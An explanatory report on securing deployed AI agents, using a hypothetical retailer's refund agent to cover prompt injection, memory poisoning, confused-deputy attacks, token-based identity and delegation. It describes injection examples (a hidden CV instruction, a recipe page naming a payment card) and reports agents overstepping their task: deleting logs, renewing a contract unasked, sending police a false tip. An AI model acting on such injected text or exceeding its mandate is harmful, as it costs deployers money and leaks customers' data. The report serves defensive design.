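# Security controls for deployed AI systems: logging, isolation, accountability and trust

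## What a deployed AI system consists of and how it can be attacked

Security controls for deployed AI systems are the technical and organisational measures that limit what a model can access and do, record what it did, and establish who is responsible for the result. The company that develops or supplies the model (the provider) is often different from the company that uses it (the deployer). A lot of ordinary software connects the model to the outside world, and this software largely determines how much damage a mistaken or manipulated model can do.

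### One request through a chatbot and through an agent

A hypothetical retailer at first runs a chatbot to answer customers' messages about their orders. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a block of text containing the retailer's standing instructions, a page of the returns policy, the conversation so far and the new message. The model generates a reply from that text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and the harness shows the reply to the customer. The reply may be wrong or may disclose something from the text the harness supplied, but no order changes until somebody reads the reply and acts on it.

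Now the retailer turns the chatbot into an agent, a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools in pursuit of a task. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call. This agent's tools are an order database, an email sender and the payment service that issues refunds. When the same message arrives, the harness adds a description of each tool and any notes in its memory about this customer from earlier sessions. This time the model outputs a structured request to look up the order. The harness passes the request to the database, using a credential that belongs to the retailer, and appends the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and requests a £35 refund, which the payment service issues.

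Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this loop as a formula. At step t the model f produces an action

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the record of every earlier action and what came back from it, and M_t is the memory that persists between sessions. Everything to the right of the bar is text that somebody or something wrote, and not all of it comes from people who work for the retailer.

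The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines the harness as the software that manages everything except the model's reasoning. The agent's actions pass through the harness, so it is a natural place to check and log them. The harness runs in an execution environment, which consists of the machine, files and network connections available to the harness and to any code the model writes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly with the US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber agencies, warns that every component added to such a system gives attackers another way in. These components include tools, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared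 between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

### Why ordinary access control falls short

Businesses already control what each employee may do. An employee logs in, and software checks the employee's role before returning a record from the database. An AI agent needs these controls too, but they assume that the program handling a request keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, which a language model does not reliably do.

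Databases once had a similar problem, in which an attacker could type a fragment of SQL, the database query language, into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database can never interpret a visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security staff not to expect the same fix for language models. He explains that a model does not handle data and instructions separately, but predicts the next token from all the text so far.

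Developers label the parts of the text a model processes by role (the deployer's rules, the user's message, the output of a tool) and train models to rank them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from that activity. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. The model apparently infers who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which anyone can imitate.

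The retailer's rule "never refund more than £50" is safer in the software that receives refund requests than in the model's instructions. In the instructions, the rule is more text for the model to process alongside everything else, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out. If the software enforces the rule, the agent cannot issue a larger refund. Similarly, it is safer to check which customer's records the agent may see before they enter the model's text than to tell the model not to disclose them afterwards.

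Credentials leave a different gap. When the agent calls the payment service, it presents an access token, a piece of data that lets its holder use a named service within stated limits. The token is genuine and identifies the software making the call, but it doesn't establish whether anyone entitled to a refund asked for this one. Surapani and colleagues note that a typical permission to send email contains no information about the task or the recipient. In their account, the model only proposes an action, and the surrounding system has to decide whether to allow it. *AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for the failure that occurs when an agent treats content under an attacker's influence as sufficient justification for an action. For example, an agent might send a file to a valid email address it found in a document, even though the address belongs to someone who should not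 receive the file.

What would a correct decision require? The same command to delete a file, character for character, can be housekeeping or sabotage depending on who gave it and why. Siu and colleagues therefore define security as a relation between an action and its context, with four conditions:

- The user's objective is a permitted one, and the work so far still serves it.
- This particular action serves it.
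- The instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- No information flows to a destination that its source has no permission to reach.

They make an exception to the source condition when a user says "follow this recipe". A stranger wrote the recipe, but its instruction to bake at 350°F is harmless because it helps the user make dinner.

As written, the exception means the source test never excludes anything. An action passes the test whenever it serves the task, and the definition already requires every action to serve the task. In one example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". They rightly call the result a violation, but their formula allows it because paying serves the shopping task. The retailer's agent is similarly exposed when it chooses which account to pay. The simplest remedy is to remove that choice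 from the model and have the payment service refund only the card used for the purchase. The other conditions are also hard to automate, because nobody has a reliable way to trace which piece of text caused an action.

### Attacks, and harm without an attacker

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Security specialists call this indirect injection because the candidate has no access to the system; in direct injection, the attacker types to the model. Such a line makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent send a payment.

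Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious information in what an agent stores for later use. Suppose an agent reads a document containing the false claim that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights, and saves the claim as a note. Later, Alice asks for a database she has no right to see, the harness supplies the note, and the agent opens the database. Siu and colleagues, who give this example, add that current benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks and so cannot detect the problem. The original document may be gone by the time the agent opens the database, which makes the cause hard to find.

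A compromised tool can cause harm without giving the model misleading text. The same framework describes a shopping agent that calls its ordering function with correct arguments, while the tampered function sends the goods to another address and returns a false confirmation. Checking the agent's request would not reveal the attack, because the request is correct. Since a tool's output goes back into the text that the model reads, the Frontier Model Forum treats a compromised tool as both malicious code and a route for prompt injection.

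The confused deputy is a much older problem, in which someone without certain privileges tricks a program that legitimately has them into misusing them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority both from its user and from its own permission to write in the directory, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler was given that permission.

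An agent can easily recreate this situation. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, fetches the figures. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker who has taken over a minor tool uses a procurement agent's broad privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but David C thinks that a language model is "inherently confusable", so some risk always remains. He passes on a blunt rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. This would severely restrict the retailer's agent. Customers cannot issue their own refunds, so an agent reading a customer's message could at most request one.

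Agents also do harm when nobody is attacking them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police and the company both confirmed this in ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was running a test on randomly selected websites, and that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

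Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a failure of written instructions. According to Anthropic's report, which it quotes, the instructions barred logins, purchases and the entry of personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

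This account does not assume that the model had an aim of its own. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for the different case in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In Philadelphia the model carried out the kind of task it had received, but by means nobody wanted. A perfect filter for hostile text would not have helped, because there was no hostile text. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) extends the point to agents that hand work to one another. Even with such a filter, these systems would still need rules about whose authority an agent uses when it does work for another agent, just as web applications still needed access control after developers learned to prevent SQL injection.

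### Kinds of control and what they cost

Some controls prevent harm, such as a cap on refunds. Others detect it, such as an alert after twenty refunds in an hour, or repair it, such as reversing a payment. How much the retailer should spend on each type depends on the action. It can often recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot retrieve a customer's address once it has been emailed to a stranger, so it should spend more on prevention for email.

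Controls also differ in reliability. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, and it gives the same answer to the same request every time. A probabilistic control is a trained model or classifier that usually, but not always, catches what it should.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for deterministic controls on the grounds that no manipulation of the model's text can override them. Its examples include the sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach), limits on files and network destinations, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. A more elaborate design, CaMeL, converts the user's command into code in a restricted language and runs it in an interpreter that tracks the source of every piece of data. Such measures determine the blast radius, which is the harm still possible when the controls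 are enforced.

Restricting what an agent can do makes it less useful. The brief discusses a proposed rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The retailer's agent has all three. It holds order histories, reads messages from strangers and sends email, and removing any of these would make it a worse support agent. Asking a person to confirm each risky step is a compromise, but it adds friction, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that users who click through such requests may provide only the illusion of oversight.

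Probabilistic controls fill part of this gap. Classifiers can examine the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity, which leaves the agent freer to work, but they miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Siu and colleagues report older results on AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection. One detector cut attackers' success by 86%, but the agent's performance on legitimate work fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. Filtering the available tools cut attackers' success by 88%, while marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's request cut it by 28% at most. In August 2026, Simon Willison described an incident in which a classifier made both kinds of error, allowing a malicious process to start and then blocking the command to stop it.

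The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining both kinds of safeguard and leaves the balance to the deployer. Government agencies are stricter. David C wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably rule out unsupervised refunds of any size. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in agents that people find convenient, but the AgentDojo figures support its description of the trade-off.

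Logging, isolation, accountability and trust each address a problem that the others don't. Logs let an investigator reconstruct which message led to which refund, but only after the money has gone, and in the procurement scenario they showed no sign of a problem. Isolation limits the loss whether or not anyone understands what went wrong, but an agent confined to the refund tool can still issue bad refunds. Accountability gives a named person or company the duty to set the cap, respond to alerts and compensate the customer. They need usable records to do this, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that when several agents share a payment decision, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused an error. Trust depends on evidence about the components, such as attestation, which is signed evidence of which software is running on a machine. Even if the retailer had that evidence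 for every component and all the software was running as shipped, it could still lose money because of one line in a customer's message.

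## Mapping what the system can reach and choosing its controls

The retailer should establish what the agent can reach before choosing any controls, because how much the retailer can lose through one line in a customer's message depends on that access. The checklist in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, begins with an inventory of every agent in use, including pilots. Each entry gives the agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. It makes sense to add the outside destinations the agent can send data to.

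### The inventory and the paths through it

Suppose the retailer now sells in the euro area, where its agent handles 10,000 messages a day and may refund up to €100 on each. The head of customer service owns the agent, and its purpose is to settle complaints about orders. The agent can read order histories, addresses and its own notes from earlier sessions. Its tools are the order database, the payment service and the email sender. Its destinations are customers' payment cards and any email address, though whoever set it up probably didn't intend email access to be that broad.

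OpenAI recommends tracing each path from untrusted text to a requested action, then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. This shows how an attacker's message could lead to a loss, which the inventory doesn't. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these controls keep harmful changes out of production.

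Here is the same exercise for the refund agent:

| Untrusted text | What the agent might do | Harm | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Request a refund | The retailer pays someone with no claim | €100 per refund, original card only |
| Customer's message | Look up a stranger's order and email the details | A stranger's address leaks | None yet |
| Delivery comment stored with an order | Email the order history to an outside address | Purchases and address leak | None yet |
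| Note saved in an earlier session | Request a refund weeks later | The retailer pays someone with no claim | €100 per refund, original card only |

Some paths need no attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The refund agent could similarly offer €100 to a customer who only wanted to complain. It would have all the permissions it needed to do so, which is why the inventory needs to include the purpose.

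The map also goes out of date. A connector that only reads data may gain the ability to write after an update, and OpenAI advises keeping any new action switched off until its owner has reviewed it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company whose support agent sorts tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions stored earlier, and weak separation between agents lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. A map drawn before the company added the scheduler would not have included this path.

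### Reach, blast radius and the size of the loss

OpenAI compares deployments by three measures. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

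For refunds, the arithmetic is simple. With n messages a day, a limit of r per message and a daily cap of C on all refunds together, the most the agent can lose in a day is

L = min(n × r, C)

With no overall cap, the blast radius in money is 10,000 × €100 = €1,000,000. A cap of €5,000 makes it 200 times smaller. The reachable surface stays the same, because the agent has the same tools and reads the same messages.

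The payment system has to enforce the cap, as it does the limit on each refund. A counter in the harness would also be outside the model, but if the retailer runs ten copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the combined cap is €50,000.

The daily figure can also understate the possible loss. If the allowance renews at midnight and nobody looks at it, an attacker can take €5,000 every day, or €70,000 in two weeks. The maximum completed effect keeps growing until somebody notices, because the allowance renews without an independent decision. The retailer can fix this by requiring an employee to release the next day's allowance whenever the agent has used up the last one.

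A low cap can also block legitimate refunds. €5,000 covers about 140 refunds of €35, so honest customers will hit the limit if more than 1.4% of the day's messages warrant a refund of that size. An attacker could also use up the allowance by mid-morning, delaying everyone else's refunds. The retailer should base the cap on its usual refund volume and pass anything above it to staff.

A cap on refunds doesn't limit the disclosure of customer data. If the agent opens one record per message, it could leak 10,000 records in a day without issuing any refunds. Requiring approval for outgoing messages helps only partly. OpenAI considers an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies that are sent only after independent approval. The approval limits what the agent sends, but it can't undo the agent's access to sensitive records or stop a leak through another permitted path. The retailer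 needs a separate limit on what the agent can read, such as a database that returns only the orders of the customer who has logged in.

### The lethal trifecta

The retailer's agent combines private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and advised people who assemble their own tools to avoid it entirely, because the three together let an attacker steal data. Even a web request, an image that loads from an outside server, or a link that the user clicks can send information out.

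Filtering out attacks is not enough to make keeping all three safe. Filter vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

Newer results are much better than 95%. In August 2026 Willison reported an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in a coding agent. None succeeded. The agent was in "auto mode", in which software approves actions in place of the user. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack through a malicious software package that he didn't think any version of auto mode could stop.

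The result is also statistically uncertain. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%, or 40 successes in 10,000 hostile messages. These attempts were not fully independent, since they came from 72 scenarios. The result is good evidence that filters have improved, but the retailer would be unwise to rely on it for a different kind of agent whose attackers can adapt.

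The remaining option is to remove one of the three capabilities. Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to restrict. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but there are fewer ways for an attacker to get data out. OpenAI's security chief said that the mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk.

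The refund agent has to read customers' messages, so the retailer can only cut the other two. It could replace free-form email with fixed templates that go to the address on the customer's account, but the agent could then no longer explain an unusual case by email or forward a complaint to the courier. The templates should also be plain text, because restricting the recipient alone would not be enough. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reported that images in those emails could send data to an outside server when the user opened them.

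The alternative is to restrict private data, so that an attacker who logs in as a customer can extract only that customer's records. This means turning away some people with honest questions, such as someone asking about a gift that a relative ordered. But it still works when a restriction on destinations fails, as one did at Salesforce in 2025. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources included an expired domain, which security researchers registered and used to receive customers' data. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

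Breaking up the trifecta doesn't protect the refund budget, because a hostile message can still win a refund from an agent that sees no private data and sends no email. Willison quotes a stricter rule from a paper on design patterns, under which once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must never be able to trigger a consequential action. A refund agent can't fully follow this rule because it issues refunds in response to customers' messages, so it still needs the cap.

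### Where to find lists of controls

A retailer that has drawn its map can check it against published lists, which differ in what they contain and how finished they are.

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued in May 2026 sorts risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
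- **Design and configuration:** the system has flaws from the start, such as permissions that it checks only once.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or somebody manipulates it.
- **Structure:** errors and attacks spread through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which component or decision caused an outcome.

The categories overlap. Under behaviour, the agencies describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Better behaviour might have prevented the deletion, but removing the permission would have too, and the retailer can verify a permission much more easily than a model's judgement. The guidance is most useful for its long lists of practices, which are available now but mostly leave the exact settings to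 the reader.

The US standards agency NIST plans more precise controls for AI systems. They will build on *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls that many organisations already use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

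Neither agent overlay is available yet. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The main update on the page is the project's new name, which follows a September executive order directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A company that already follows SP 800-53 can apply the general catalogue to its agents, but it has to adapt the controls itself.

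OWASP, an open-source community for software security, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the list draws on real incidents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces entries that include agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The retailer can use these entries to find rows missing from its table. For example, checking the table for memory poisoning would bring up the note saved in an earlier session.

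A risk list still has to be turned into controls. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, matches each risk to controls and cross-references the Five Eyes guidance. For goal hijack, he recommends separating system instructions from outside data and treating all retrieved text as untrusted until it has been validated. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a community guide for people who build and defend agents, covers identity, runtime protection, supply chains and testing.

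OWASP also keeps an older list for applications built on language models, with or without agents. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in September, together with an Agent Control Standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* that "excessive agency", which roughly means that an application has more power than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. For now, the retailer would do best to use OWASP's agent list to find gaps and the Five Eyes guidance to choose controls.

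### Low-risk tasks only, or more autonomy over time

The sources disagree about whether the retailer should let an agent issue refunds at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and refunds hardly fit that description, even with a cap. The agencies would also want the retailer to consider whether it could simplify or abolish a repetitive process before handing it to an agent.

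The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. Test results can change with small differences in wording, tests cover only some real conditions, and an agent may behave differently during evaluation. Security tools and standards are immature, and rules written for human staff don't always work for software that acts on its own. Until this improves, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

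OpenAI recommends starting with a narrow purpose and considering more capabilities as a team gains evidence that its limits work. Before each expansion, the team should know what extra authority it is granting, confirm that someone has approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery will still be adequate. OpenAI argues against simply staying narrow because controls that obstruct legitimate work discourage adoption or drive people to less governed tools. For example, if a support worker pastes customer complaints into a personal chatbot account, none of the controls in the retailer's inventory apply. This risk is real, although OpenAI sells agents and benefits when companies give them more to do.

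The two positions have much in common. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing autonomy, and OpenAI's checklist requires an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. They differ mainly over where expansion should stop for now. The US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), takes a third approach. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of AI in payments and customer service, and sorts agents into risk tiers.

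The disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Three thousand correct refunds in a row would suggest an error rate below about 0.1% on ordinary messages, but would reveal little about attackers, who may wait until the limit is high enough to justify an attack. On this point the Five Eyes agencies have the stronger case. But OpenAI refers to evidence about the limits, and the retailer can test some of those without predicting what the model will do. It can send the payment system requests totalling €5,001 and check whether the system refuses the last euro. If the cap holds and staff handle the refunds above it, raising it to €6,000 adds at most €1,000 a day to the retailer's possible losses. There is no comparable test of whether the model will disclose another customer's address, so the agent should still have no access to other customers' records, however well its first months go.

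## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

The order database can withhold other customers' records from the agent only if each request identifies the customer it concerns. The database must also check that the request isn't from another program using a stolen password. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may have what it requests. Through delegation, one party permits another to act for it within stated limits.

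Suppose a customer named Maria signs in to the retailer's website to report a cracked kettle. Signing in authenticates her. She opens a support chat and allows the agent to look up her orders, which is delegation. The agent requests order 8812, and the database authorises the request after checking that the order is Maria's.

### Whose account the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it sign in as a person. Customers can't issue refunds, so the retailer's agent would have to use the account of a support worker, say Jonas. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, people already commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. Sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it later. The agent also gets all of Jonas's other permissions, and the retailer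 can't lock the agent out without locking Jonas out too.

A service account belongs to the company, so the agent's actions aren't recorded under an employee's name. But companies often let several programs share one account, usually through an API key, a fixed string that any program that has it can use. A chatbot, a refund agent and a nightly reporting script then all appear in the log under the same name. If the refund agent has its own identity, the log can show both the agent and the customer it was working for.

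| Account the agent uses | Payment log for a €35 refund | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas's | Jonas refunded Maria | Whether Jonas or the agent did it |
| Shared service account | Support software refunded Maria | Which program did it, and in whose session |
| Its own, with delegation | Refund agent refunded Maria, in Maria's session | Which text led the agent to request it |

Most companies do not yet do what the last row describes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technology for identifying agents, cites an industry poll in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having independent identities.

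It can still be unclear what an agent's name refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent (a model configured with particular instructions and tools) and the workload, which is one running copy of the software. If the retailer runs ten copies of its refund agent, it has one agent and ten workloads. The retailer needs to identify the specific copy if somebody tampers with one machine, and the model version if refunds go wrong after a model update. OpenAI therefore recommends treating an agent's identity as a combination of facts, including its software components, the runtime, the task and the session.

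### One refund, from sign-in to payment

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues the access tokens. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, describe how to apply OAuth and related standards to agents. Combined with OpenAI's account of task tokens, their design would handle Maria's request like this:

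1. Maria signs in, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey. She approves the agent's access on the retailer's own sign-in page, so the agent never handles her credentials.
2. The runtime, which is the running copy of the agent's software, proves its identity to the authorisation server with a short-lived certificate.
3. The server issues a task token that ties together Maria, this runtime and the purpose of the task.
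4. The model requests a €35 refund. The harness presents the task token and the agent's own credential to the server, and exchanges them for a narrower token that only the payment service will accept.
5. The payment service checks the new token, applies its own limits and issues the refund.

The certificate in step 2 comes from a workload identity system. The most established is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each workload a name consisting of a trust domain, here the retailer's own systems, and a path such as `support/refund-agent`. Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, checks requests for certificates. SPIRE compares details of the requesting process, including its system account, the fingerprint of its software image and details of the machine, with what the retailer registered for that name. A rogue program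 on the same machine therefore can't obtain the refund agent's certificate just by requesting it, and the retailer doesn't have to store a password for the agent.

The exchange in step 4 produces a token with these fields:

| Field | Value for Maria's refund | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Maria's customer number | The order belongs to this customer |
| Acting agent (`act`) | Refund agent | This agent may request refunds |
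| Audience (`aud`) | Payment service | The token is for this service |
| Scope (`scope`) | One refund on order 8812, up to €100 | The request falls within it |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 14:15, fifteen minutes after issue | That time has not passed |

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identifier in a field called `client_id` instead, but the user and the agent are still identified separately. The scope in the table is more precise than an ordinary OAuth scope, which is a short label such as "create refunds" with no order number or amount. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows such details to be included.

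The subject field works differently for the two services. Maria has a right to see her own orders, so she can delegate it, and the order database can return exactly what she could see herself. She has no right to issue refunds, so that authority must come from the retailer's policy. Her customer number in the refund token limits the agent's authority to her orders. These fields provide the distinction that the compiler at Tymshare couldn't make, but they don't establish that the kettle was cracked, or even that Maria wants a refund.

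Something also has to turn "my kettle arrived cracked" into a request for a token covering order 8812. Kasselman and colleagues' draft does not cover this step. If the model does it, a hostile message can influence which permissions the agent requests. The retailer could have Maria select the order from a list before the chat opens, so that ordinary software sets the token's scope.

If the right refund turns out to be €140, the agent needs a new token. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to record the approval and issue the wider permission. A click on "approve" in the chat window isn't enough, because the payment service would then have to rely on the harness's report that somebody had agreed.

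Inside the payment service, several smaller programs may handle the refund in turn. If they pass the access token along, an attacker who finds it in a log or crash report could reuse it to request a larger refund. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token on arrival for a transaction token, which fixes the details of a single transaction. Someone who steals the transaction token for Maria's €35 refund can't use it to send €100.

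### Keeping credentials out of the model's text

The draft forbids giving the language model access to any credential, because a hostile message could cause the model to disclose it. To refund €35 on order 8812, for example, the model only has to output the request, and other software can attach the credential.

A credential broker, or token vault, is a service that stores credentials and supplies them when a program needs them. The harness sends the broker a reference to the credential, and the broker either calls the payment service itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. If an older system, such as the courier's website, accepts only a fixed API key, the broker can hold the key so that neither the model nor the harness needs a copy.

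Otsuka and colleagues write that stealing from an agent behind such a vault "yields nothing usable". That is roughly right if the broker makes the call itself, but if it returns a token, an attacker who controls the harness can use the token until it expires. In both designs, a manipulated model can still request a refund that nobody is owed, and the broker will supply a valid credential for it. The broker also holds the credentials for every service the agent uses, so a break-in there could do more damage than a break-in at one agent.

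### What a shorter lifetime achieves

NIST reports that developers often leave API keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Suppose an attacker finds a key that is valid for 90 days, or a token that is valid for 15 minutes. The ratio of usable time is

(90 × 24 × 60) / 15 = 129,600 / 15 = 8,640

The possible loss shrinks by a smaller factor. The payment service caps refunds at €5,000 a day, and a program can reach that cap with fifty €100 refunds in well under 15 minutes. If the cap resets every midnight and nobody notices, the 90-day key could cost the retailer €450,000. A 15-minute token that covers all refunds could cost €5,000, or €10,000 if midnight falls within its lifetime. The short-lived token therefore cuts the possible loss by a factor of 45 to 90, which is a large improvement but far less than the 8,640-fold reduction in lifetime. Limiting the token to one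 refund on order 8812 reduces the possible loss to €100.

The refund cap does not limit data theft. At ten records a second, an attacker could copy 9,000 customer records in 15 minutes. A token that works only for Maria's orders prevents this, however long the token lasts.

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anybody who holds them. The alternative is proof of possession, as in the DPoP standard, where the agent signs each request with a private key that stays on its machine and the service rejects any token that arrives without a matching signature. A token copied from a log is then useless on its own. Otsuka and colleagues consider this especially valuable for agents, whose tokens tend to last longer than those from human sessions and pass through more tools and intermediaries.

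Short token lifetimes and signatures don't help much against an attacker who controls the agent's machine. The agent renews its tokens automatically, so the attacker gets a new one every 15 minutes. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the issuing system reassess the agent's software and environment at each renewal, using hardware evidence where the risk justifies it. This could detect altered software, but not prompt injection, which leaves the software unchanged.

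### Sub-agents and authority that grows

Suppose the refund agent passes customers' photos of damaged goods to a sub-agent, which then queries an agent run by the courier. If the sub-agent uses the refund agent's credentials, the services it calls can't tell the two apart. A participant raised this problem at the IETF's July 2026 meeting and proposed a format, PEDIGREE, that records each hand-over separately. According to the minutes, one listener asked how agents could share a credential at all if using it requires a private key, and another suggested that existing OAuth methods could prevent the sharing. These objections apply well to a sub-agent on another machine, but one inside the same harness may have access to the same key, so it still needs its own identity and its own narrower token.

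Each hand-over should leave the next agent with no more authority than the previous one had. If A_k is the set of actions allowed after k hand-overs, the rule is

A_k ⊆ A_{k−1}

Security specialists call this scope attenuation. The refund agent may read Maria's orders and request one refund. The photo agent needs only the photos attached to order 8812, and the courier's agent needs only the parcel number.

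The rule is easy to break in practice. Suppose the photo agent also has an old service account that can open every customer's photos, and it uses that account for convenience. Each service receives a valid credential and grants the request, but the chain can now reach data that Maria could not open herself. A hostile message to the refund agent could exploit this, with the photo agent as the confused deputy.

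Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons why companies struggle to enforce attenuation. No widely deployed token format carries a chain of delegation that each service can verify cryptographically. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably determine whether the courier's "manage claims" is broader than the retailer's "create refunds". They say no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth hand-over, which person authorised the action.

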